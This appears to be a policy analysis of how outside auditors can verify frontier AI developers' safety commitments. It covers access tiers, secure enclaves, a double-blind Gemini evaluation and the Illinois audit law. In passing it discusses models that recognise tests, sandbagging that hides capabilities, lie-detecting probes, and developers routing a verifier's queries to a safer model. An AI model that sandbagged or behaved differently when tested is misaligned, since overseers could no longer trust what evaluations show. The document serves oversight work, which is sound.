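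Banning evaluators from working at two companies at once would do little harm if the ban applied to individuals, because an organisation could send a separate team to each company. If it applied to organisations, METR or Apollo Research could serve only one developer at a time, and few others could take their place. Having the company watch evaluators may limit the evidence more, because staff will be less frank in front of a colleague from the legal department. The company could instead monitor what evaluators do at its terminals and leave interviews private.

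### Private data, hazardous findings and cost

Conversations with a chatbot can contain medical, financial or family secrets, so privacy is a good reason to restrict access to logs of real use, and sometimes to training data. Privacy has no bearing on tests that use the verifier's own questions, and little bearing on the security of the weights. According to Hurel and colleagues, the British government listed privacy in 2025 among the reasons that evaluators struggle to get the information they need.

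Removing names from conversations helps protect users' privacy, though an unusual story can still identify someone. It is safer to run the verifier's program where the data is held and release only the totals. If the verifier wants to know how often safeguards failed in real conversations, the developer can run the verifier's grading program on its own servers and return the number of failures and the total number of conversations. MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI, runs a similar platform called MedPerf, which tests medical AI on private data that never leaves the institution holding it. The verifier still has to trust that the developer ran the right program on the right conversations.

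An audit report that explains a jailbreak could help attackers use it. A detailed description of a safeguard could also show them how to get round it, a problem the Frontier Model Forum raises. The Forum also wants stronger security guarantees from assessors who receive a model with fewer safeguards, because anyone who stole that access could misuse the model straight away.

These are reasons to store results carefully and delay publishing some details. They do not apply to most findings about compliance, since no attacker benefits from knowing that an officer reviewed a risk two weeks late. Hurel and colleagues recommend agreed procedures for disclosure, including a requirement that evaluators tell the developer about a dangerous ability within a set number of hours. The developer's time to respond should also have a fixed limit, because if publication must wait for a fix, the developer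 can prevent publication by never fixing the problem.

The last objection is that audits are slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests properly requires a nearly identical model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a lot of computing power. Even then the results will differ somewhat, because models' answers vary at random. Few experts understand both the testing and the danger being tested for, such as biological weapons. This objection matters most for repeating tests and running large fine-tuning experiments, and least for reading records.

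The forum itself suggests repeating only the results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That would suit commitment B. If a company ran 40 tests and three came close to the threshold, the verifier could repeat those three. It should also repeat a few of the others, chosen at random, because staff who know which results will be checked have less reason to be careful with the rest.

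### Control over the published report

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that the findings would reveal trade secrets.

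*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all of its work, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. With new firms, it keeps the right to review and approve reports until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over entire reports, and that its edits usually take out secret details.

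The story relies on anonymous sources and describes a negotiation, so the opening demands may be dropped. OpenAI's published terms for Apollo Research in November were better, since they bar OpenAI from removing confidential evidence merely because a finding is unfavourable. But the replies confirm part of the story. Anthropic's exception for new firms could cover many audits, because a law requiring audits will bring in firms that have never worked with Anthropic. OpenAI says it does not want to approve whole reports, but it had that right over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

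Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. For example, METR's template for a safety plan requires new tests each time effective compute doubles, but in 2025 Anthropic redacted how much effective compute had grown from one model to the next.

A verifier can often deal with this overlap by publishing its conclusion without the underlying figure. For example, it could write that effective compute never more than doubled between one round of tests and the next. Readers would then know that the company had kept its promise, without rivals learning much about how it had trained the model. This works best when the plan states a definite limit. If the promise is vague, readers need the details to judge whether the verifier's conclusion is fair.

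### Interfaces, reading rooms and contracts

For white-box tests, the verifier can send prompts and a probe to the developer's server, which runs the model and returns only the probe's scores or a compressed set of activations.

An audit requires little data to leave the building. The lie-detecting probes that Goyal, Cen and Ho tested needed 256 numbers per layer for each reply. At two bytes a number, 3,000 replies come to about 1.5 megabytes for one layer. A terabyte of weights is roughly 650,000 times larger, so a developer could strictly limit outgoing data and still allow the audit.

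If such an interface offers only the tools the developer has chosen, the verifier cannot follow an unexpected lead. The verifier also cannot see what happens on the server, so a dishonest developer could run a different model or return false activations.

The developer can let the verifier read documents in a reading room, on a company computer that cannot copy or send files. The model weights can be kept elsewhere, so the objection that they might be stolen does not apply. The verifier could still memorise a training secret, but could not leave with a copy of thousands of pages of code.

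Reading rooms are slow, however. The Hugging Face investigators had far more text than they could read and gave most of it to AI agents, so a verifier may need an approved AI model in the room. The verifier also leaves without proof of what it read, but it can keep a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the company later produces a different version of the officer's memo, the hashes will not match. The contract must also require the company to keep the original, because nobody can reconstruct a memo from its hash.

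Contracts can address risks that locked rooms cannot. Hurel and colleagues suggest clauses that bar evaluators from using what they learn to compete and from collecting outputs for distillation, and that require them to destroy data afterwards. These terms deter established firms, which have a reputation and money to lose, but they cannot undo a leak to a competitor. The destruction clause could also hurt the audit, because a verifier needs its notes if the developer disputes a finding. It would be better to seal the notes and leave them with a third party.

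Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review the pattern of an evaluator's queries to catch attempts to copy the model. But a developer that reads the queries also learns the test, and could train its next model to pass it. A cap on the number of queries, or on the total length of the answers, limits copying without revealing the questions.

Rules on redaction determine how much of the result the public sees. OpenAI told Reuters that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts, but the size of a cut is a poor guide to its importance. A company could delete one date and hide that the officer's review came after staff had started using the model. Deleting ten pages on training, on the other hand, might not affect the conclusions. A better rule would require the verifier to mark every cut, give the general reason for it and state whether it affects a conclusion. Readers would still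 have to trust the verifier about the effect on conclusions, unless someone independent, such as a regulator, gets the full text.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that runs agreed code on encrypted data so that neither party sees the other's secrets. Trask and colleagues explain that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip encrypts all of the enclave's memory with a new temporary key, so the computer's owner can inspect the memory but sees only scrambled data.

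Users also have to know which software is running inside the enclave, since a program could send their data out. Attestation lets them check this. As the enclave loads each layer of software, from the basic firmware to the application, it records a hash of that layer. The chip then signs a report of the hashes, which must also contain a random number the user has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The user compares the hashes with the expected ones and sends data only if they all match.

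A matching hash proves that the software is a particular file, but not that the file is harmless. Users therefore need to read the source code and be able to build an identical file from it. They cannot do this for the lowest layers, which the chipmakers Intel and AMD keep closed, so they have to trust those companies. If the chip's secrets do not leak and the software has no serious flaw, the cloud provider and the chipmaker would have to collude to read the data or fake the result.

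That protects one user from the owner of the computer, but the two parties to an audit also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues compare them to two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both approve a short program that compares their balances, outputs only the answer and deletes the rest. They then check that the enclave is running this program and send in their balances.

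### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced that they had used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in a family Google released in 2025, so it was not Google's most capable model when it was tested.

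AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, was the evaluator. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test run by MLCommons, taken from a reserve that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Google wanted to hide the model's weights and some of the code that runs it, while AVERI wanted to hide the prompts and the model's replies.

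The software that managed the exchange was PySyft, made by the nonprofit OpenMined. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and testing code.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed list of hashes and checks them.
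4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange dummy versions of the model or test to practise on.
5. Each party uploads its real code and secret material, and may black out parts of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code only if both have approved, and sends the results to whoever the parties have agreed should get them.

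In the sixth step, each side must approve code that it cannot fully read. Even a secret program consists of elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers, so the parties agree on a list of operations that cannot send data out of the enclave. A tool then confirms that the blacked-out passages use only those operations. AVERI could in principle approve a passage without knowing what it calculated, because it would know that the passage could not leak the prompts.

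In the pilot, the enclave ran on Google's cloud, on a computer with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 chip. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the replies. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a small amount of data, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation of the same model, using its own secret prompts to try to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

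The attestation showed that the enclave was running the expected software on genuine hardware, so a verifier can check where its questions are going before it sends them. It did not show that the weights were the ones customers use, because the hashes that Trask and colleagues describe cover the software, and Google loaded the weights separately. To close this gap, the enclave could also hash the weights, and Google's public servers could attest to the same hash.

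### Gaps in the pilot

The most important gap is that some of Google's code stayed secret without passing the check on its operations. Running Gemini using only openly available components would have taken an engineering effort that the team judged too large for the project. AVERI knew about this gap and accepted it.

Google was also partly checking itself, because its services signed and verified the attestation report and it supplied the operating system inside the enclave. That system's source code is open, but outsiders cannot rebuild an identical copy because each build includes private signing keys. Enclaves are supposed to protect users from the cloud provider, which here was also the company AVERI had to hide its questions from.

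Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is true only if the uninspected code leaked nothing and Google's verification service gave accurate results. There is no sign that either condition failed, and Google had little reason to cheat on a demonstration. But a bad result in a real audit might delay a release, so a verifier would want a different company to host the enclave or at least to verify the attestation.

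None of the partners published a safety score for the model, so the public cannot tell from the pilot whether Gemini is safe. The pilot is evidence only that the method works. The technical report has 30 authors, who all work for organisations that took part, half of them for Google. AVERI took no payment for the work and accepts no cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

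Even so, the pilot went well beyond the 2024 trial, in which Anthropic and the British AI institute tested an earlier version of the system with GPT-2, an old model whose weights are public, and five rows of a public set of biology questions. Transferring the material and running the test took just over a minute. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that it did not protect any real secrets. The trial did show that the system worked and which security features were missing. The 2026 pilot is better evidence that organisations will trust the method, because Google and AVERI took part even though both had something to lose.

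The next difficulty is model size. The pilot ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would need 25 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues want to link many enclaves through encrypted connections but have not yet done so for this purpose. Their figure of under 5% for an enclave's computing overhead comes from Nvidia's measurements of its own chip, not from the pilot.

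Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust the hardware. A developer would publish a commitment to its weights, similar to a hash, and then prove that each answer came from those weights without revealing them. Producing these proofs is still very slow. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites a system that took about an hour on 128 processors to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2, and another that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is far smaller than a frontier model. If every query needed its own proof, the second system would take almost three days to cover the 299 queries for commitment C, and about nine months for 30,000.

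### What an enclave could do for an audit

Secret test questions are most valuable for commitments B and C. A developer that has never seen the questions cannot train its model on them, whether deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined.

For commitment C, the enclave would have to contain the model along with the filters and instructions that customers get, and the approved code would have to treat every prompt the same way. Over an ordinary connection, a developer could recognise the verifier's account and route its questions to a safer model. The enclave would prevent this only if someone can inspect the code that chooses the model.

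A model that can recognise tests could still do so when the test is hidden from the developer, because the model processes prompts unencrypted inside the enclave, as Gemini did in the pilot. Investigating this would require white-box access, which an enclave might provide. The verifier could send in a probe, run it on the model's activations and take out only the scores. The pilot covered only prompts and replies, so nobody has yet shown that a developer would accept such a probe on a frontier model.

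The same approach could protect users' privacy. A developer and a verifier could approve a program that counts safeguard failures in real conversations, run it in an enclave and release only the totals. This would prove which program had run, unlike the arrangement in which the developer runs it alone. The verifier would still need a separate record of traffic to check that the developer had supplied all the conversations, since logs can have gaps like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

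An enclave is almost useless for commitment E, because encryption does not make a memo, a system log or an interview more reliable.

### Objections that remain

Interfaces and reading rooms already meet most of the objection that an audit could expose the weights to theft, and enclaves could meet more of it if they can hold larger models. No technology can make an evaluator forget a training method, but developers can reduce the risk of a leak by showing each evaluator only the part of the training record that bears on its question, or by starting with an outdated training run, as Apollo Research suggests. They can also ask evaluators not to join a rival for some months afterwards. A verifier still has to learn something valuable to check a promise about training, so a developer that wants anyone to believe the promise has to accept some risk.

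Cost is also still a problem, though computing power accounts for little of it. Trask and colleagues write that in early enclave trials, such as the one in 2024, the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review. Each approval also covers only one version of the code. Frontier developers constantly update the software that runs their models, and each update changes the hashes and requires another review. Trask and colleagues hope that attestation will eventually become as routine as the padlock symbol in a web browser, but each evaluation currently needs its own negotiation.

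Developers also have a financial motive to withhold findings, which no security measure addresses. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more in possible stock-market listings, and an unfavourable audit could lower them. A company might therefore call a finding confidential when it is only embarrassing. To make this harder, the developer could list what it considers secret before the evaluator starts work, when neither side knows what the findings will be.

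## Access that standards propose and laws grant

Most verifiers see only what a developer agrees to show them. A law can change that, and so can a proposed standard if enough companies and auditors adopt it. Two proposed standards appeared in January 2026, six months before Illinois became the first US state to give an auditor a legal right to a developer's records.

### Four grades of audit

The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues grade an audit by how much confidence it justifies. Each level includes the access from the level below it.

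| Level | Length | Access the auditor gets | What it can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with written reasoning, word probabilities and the option to switch filters off; an organisation chart; written assurances | Gaps between documents and practice; models nobody mentioned; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
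| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to the main systems; samples of training and test logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews in several departments | Problems in anything it did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; internal messages about safety and security | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
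| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; inspections at short notice by several independent teams | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors look mainly for mistakes and carelessness at the lower two levels, and also try to catch lies at the upper two. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, so for commitment E (the officer's review before internal use) it would probably accept the signed memo. An AAL-2 auditor relies mostly on evidence it has gathered itself. In an example from the paper, it could report that a company's "release gate was followed for this deployment". AAL-2 is therefore the lowest level at which an audit can establish much about whether a company followed its plan.

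Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. These might be companies that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. The paper does not assign the upper levels to anyone, but suggests governments might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

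The upper levels are not yet feasible. AAL-3 requires a company to account for its computing power well enough to reveal an undisclosed training run. AAL-4 adds hardware that attests to what it is running, and auditors would destroy sample chips to check for tampering. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

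They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. Apollo Research's four-month placement at OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but it focuses on whether models try to undermine their developers' control. An AAL-2 audit would also examine how the company makes decisions and whether it follows its own policies.

### Three tiers for testing a model

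Charnock and colleagues propose three tiers of access for the narrower job of testing models for dangerous abilities. They consider access to the model, information about it, and time separately, because a company may give plenty of one but little of another.

| Tier | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, to versions from during training and to a helpful-only version; written reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt; subjects left out of the training data; assurances about internal tests; how the safety filters work | At least 20 business days |
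| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning; word probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; the filters' responses | How the company ran its own tests; settings and tools of the released product | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the tester defines; direct access to the filters | Contents of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on which staff can use the model | More than 20 business days |

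As in the first scheme, each tier includes the ones below it. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the test results. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for developers today. Some evaluators have received less access than AL1 provides. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, for example, had about a week.

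Even the lowest tiers of both proposals go beyond an ordinary customer account by including unreleased versions of the model, its written reasoning and the option to switch filters off. Both put grey-box access in the middle and white-box access higher up. They differ on some details, for example that AAL-1 includes word probabilities and AL1 does not.

The more important difference is that the tiers for testing models include no minutes, decision records or interviews. An evaluator with AL3 access could study a model's activations for two months without learning whether the officer in commitment E had reviewed the model's risks. AAL-2 is more useful for checking plan compliance, even though it gives less access to the model than AL3 does.

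Neither paper tested its cut-offs. Brundage and colleagues adapted assurance levels from accounting, nuclear power, aviation and arms control, and they attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates. Charnock and colleagues relied on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and they acknowledge that their tiers may not match what companies provide in private. No experiment has shown that an AAL-2 auditor catches breaches that an AAL-1 auditor would miss, or measured how many.

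The simulated audits by Goyal, Cen and Ho are the closest thing to such an experiment, and they raise a doubt about one limit of AL2. In their test for lies, a verifier with activations from a single hidden layer gained most of the benefit of full access. Charnock and colleagues class reading activations as a grey-box method but leave it out of AL2, so an AL2 evaluator could fine-tune a model but could not run a probe on it. The omission is understandable, because AL2 describes the best access that companies had already given, and in January Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. But this means the limit is based on past practice rather than on what evaluators need.

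### European rules on access

Charnock and colleagues designed their tiers partly to interpret the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3 but stress that the code is open to interpretation.

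The code is more definite on some terms. It treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. For monitoring after release, evaluators must get the versions of a model with the fewest safety measures, along with the model's written reasoning. Those versions would help an evaluator check commitment B, that a model is below a biological threshold, because trained refusals would be less likely to hide what the model can do. Evaluation teams must also receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where appropriate to the risk and the method, so a developer and an evaluator can disagree about whether a particular item is appropriate.

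These terms cover tests of the model and would not necessarily give a verifier the officer's memo or a list of who can copy the weights.

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a risk on a European scale. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This right is much stronger than any private auditor's, but an outside verifier benefits from it only if appointed by the Commission.

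### California, New York and the White House accord

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give a verifier no access, because neither requires an audit. Both require large developers to summarise how outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four-point accord as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight.

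*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed that by 31 December it will set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

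None of these five commitments specifies what the auditor may see or when an audit must be finished. The order is also odd, because the auditor arrives a month before the company must have the standards in place. A company could use that month well by letting the auditor point out standards too vague to check. It could also hire an auditor, show it very little and still meet every deadline.

The accord leaves open who checks the auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), the head of the assessment firm Schellman, calls this a giant loophole. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, since Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, but Brundage and colleagues make a similar point. They want a nonprofit body, modelled on the American overseer of accounting firms, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Illinois did not create such a body either. Its law requires auditors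 to have "demonstrated competence" but does not say who judges it, so in practice the developer decides when it chooses an auditor.

### The Illinois audit clause

Illinois enacted SB 315 as Public Act 104-0538. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with no House amendments. The enacted audit clause is the same as the one the Senate passed. Sources differ on the signing date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 July 2026, and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) includes a photograph of the signing with the same date. *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives 7 July.

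From 1 January 2028, the act requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section that contains this requirement. The section also requires the developer to follow its own plan, publish a report on each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Under the Illinois law, the duty to follow a plan begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, so an auditor hired that day would have no past compliance with a plan to check. It could check the developer's model reports and public statements from the previous year, because the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not delay the duties that cover them. The audit clause sets no date for finishing an audit, so the first audit reports may not appear until 2029.

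The plan has to cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, so an auditor needs records of computing use to work out which models the audit covers. A company could train a dangerous model efficiently enough to stay below that threshold.

The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. This strong right to documents should cover test results, minutes and access lists, because an auditor cannot judge compliance without them. But the clause does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary, or what happens if the auditor and developer disagree.

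An auditor that doesn't get the materials it asked for can decline to sign the report or explain in it what was missing, since the report has to describe the information the auditor reviewed. The state's leverage is less direct. The bill, as the Illinois Senate sent it to the House, lists the offences that carry a fine, which can be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The list includes skipping the audit and failing to follow one's own plan, but not withholding materials from an auditor. The attorney general would have to argue that an audit without those materials was not the audit the law requires.

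To protect trade secrets, security or public safety, the developer may impose rules on the auditor. It can require the auditor to read materials on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking, copying and removing anything. The clause puts no explicit limit on these rules, but a ban on all notes would make it hard to meet the "generally accepted auditing standards" that the act requires. Elsewhere, the act mentions auditors' "work papers, notes, or derivative documents", so legislators evidently expected auditors to keep some record of what they saw.

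The clause gives the auditor no right to interview staff. It does require a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have been given real power to carry out the plan, and an auditor could argue that it cannot judge this from an organisation chart. But an employee who talks to the auditor may be taking a risk, because the act's whistleblower section protects certain safety staff who report violations to the state, federal authorities, their superiors or colleagues with authority to investigate, and does not list the auditor.

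An Illinois auditor's right to documents is close to AAL-2, but the auditor is not guaranteed interviews or grey-box access, so the audit does not match any AAL exactly. The clause also does not specify whether the auditor must give limited or reasonable assurance, so readers would have to compare auditors' descriptions of their methods to judge how much to rely on each finding.

A federal audit could eventually replace the Illinois one. The act lets the state accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. The White House accord is unlikely to qualify because it is a voluntary pledge with no stated audit requirements. A future federal document might qualify, but under the act its audits would need to cover only the assessment of catastrophic risk and the reporting of safety incidents, not compliance with the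 whole plan. The state could therefore accept an audit that does not cover commitment D, the protection of the weights.

### Whether "materials" includes the model

The act does not define "materials". If the word includes the model, the auditor can demand to test it. If it means only documents and records, the auditor can test versions that customers cannot use only if the developer agrees.

The argument for including the model rests on the auditor's task, which is to report whether the developer followed its plan and avoided materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose the developer states that its model is below a biological threshold, and its only evidence is a test that the model partly refused to answer. The auditor may be unable to judge the statement without testing a helpful-only version, which would make that version reasonably necessary. The list of materials is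 also open-ended, beginning with "including, but not limited to".

Two other parts of the act offer some support. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which suggests that an audit involves more than checking dates. But such people are also useful for spotting a badly designed test in a written report. Also, under the act, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can give its auditor an unreleased model without first publishing a report on it. This only removes an obstacle to access, however. California's SB 53 contains much the same exemption and requires no audit, so the exemption is weak evidence of what Illinois legislators meant by "materials".

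The wording of the clause favours the narrower reading. Its only example of materials is unredacted versions of published documents. The rules a developer may impose, such as limits on note-taking and copying, also suit documents better than models. The act defines "frontier model" and "model weight" and uses both terms elsewhere, but neither appears in the sentence on access. It also refers to "third-party evaluators", whose involvement the developer must summarise in its report on each new model. A court could conclude that testing models is the evaluators' job and that the auditor's job is to check compliance.

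In the legislative debate, supporters such as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights defended the audit as modest because it would not evaluate the model's capability.

The narrower reading seems more likely as a general rule, though the phrase "reasonably necessary" leaves room for exceptions. An auditor would have the strongest case if it asked for a limited number of queries to a particular version to check a particular promise in the plan. A request for the weights would be much harder to defend, since access through an interface would usually be enough and would carry less risk for the developer. Until a court rules, an auditor should settle the question in its contract, before it has found anything that might make the developer less cooperative.

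### Who sees the full report

The auditor gives its report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe the type of information it removed and why, but it doesn't have to say whether the redactions affect the auditor's conclusions.

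State officials can ask for access to the report, but the act guarantees them only a version "with redactions". This is surprising, because only the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the act. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports from public-records requests when the agency or attorney general holds them, so legislators expected officials to obtain one sometimes. The attorney general might get it through an investigation or a lawsuit. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so it should still exist.

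The developer's directors might see the full report too, but the act does not require this. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body to receive every report unredacted and to be able to inspect the audit itself. They also want someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor. Illinois forbids financial ties between the auditor and the developer and any fee that depends on the findings, but the developer may still pay the auditor, and it chooses whom to hire the following year.

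### Testing the clause on five commitments

If the invented developer must undergo an Illinois audit and cooperates only as far as the clause clearly requires, the auditor gets documents and records but no interviews or special access to the model.

| Commitment | What the auditor can examine | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| A. Listed tests before release | Test logs, result files and release records | Whether staff ran the tests, and on which version |
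| B. Model below the biological threshold | Test reports, transcripts and the memo on the threshold | Whether the evidence is sound, but not whether the claim is true |
| C. Safeguards fail on under 1% of requests | The set of requests and the developer's count of failures | The failure rate, if it can also query the public product |
| D. Weights protected | Access lists, security policies and reports of trial break-ins | Whether the listed protections exist, but not whether they would stop the attacker |
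| E. Officer's review before internal use | The memo, system logs and computing records | Whether the review came first, but not how carefully the officer weighed the risk |

For commitment A, the clause gives the auditor almost everything it needs, provided that the logs are complete and it can date them reliably.

The security rules can hinder an audit of Commitment C even if nobody disputes what "materials" means. The auditor is entitled to see the defined set of harmful requests, but the developer can forbid it to copy the set or take it away. The auditor then has to send its 299 queries from the developer's premises, where the developer may recognise them. Using an ordinary customer account would avoid disputes about access to the model, but the account could be banned. To solve this, the two sides could agree in advance that the auditor can load the set into an account that is exempt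 from bans but has the same filters as everyone else's.

For commitment B, documents can be enough for a damaging finding, such as a low score that depended on refusals nobody corrected for. But if the transcripts look sound, the auditor still cannot rule out sandbagging. It should then report that the developer followed its testing procedure, without implying that it has confirmed the model's limits.

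The auditor has similar trouble with commitment D. It can check the access list, but it cannot insist that someone attempt a theft as a test, because such a test is not a "material" on any ordinary reading. If the developer has hired outside testers, their report is a material, and the auditor can demand the full version. A developer that never commissioned a test has nothing to hand over, but the auditor can still ask what evidence supports the commitment and report that there is none.

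The memo and system logs for commitment E clearly count as materials, but the auditor may have to persuade the developer that it reasonably needs computing records to look for models that nobody reviewed.

Illinois could fix several of these weaknesses with small amendments that state that materials include queries to any model the plan covers, give auditors a right to private interviews, and add auditors to the list of people to whom staff can safely report. From January 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish a yearly report with any changes it recommends to the act. The first report is due around the time the first audits finish, so the agency may have little experience to draw on unless auditors tell it early which requests developers refused.
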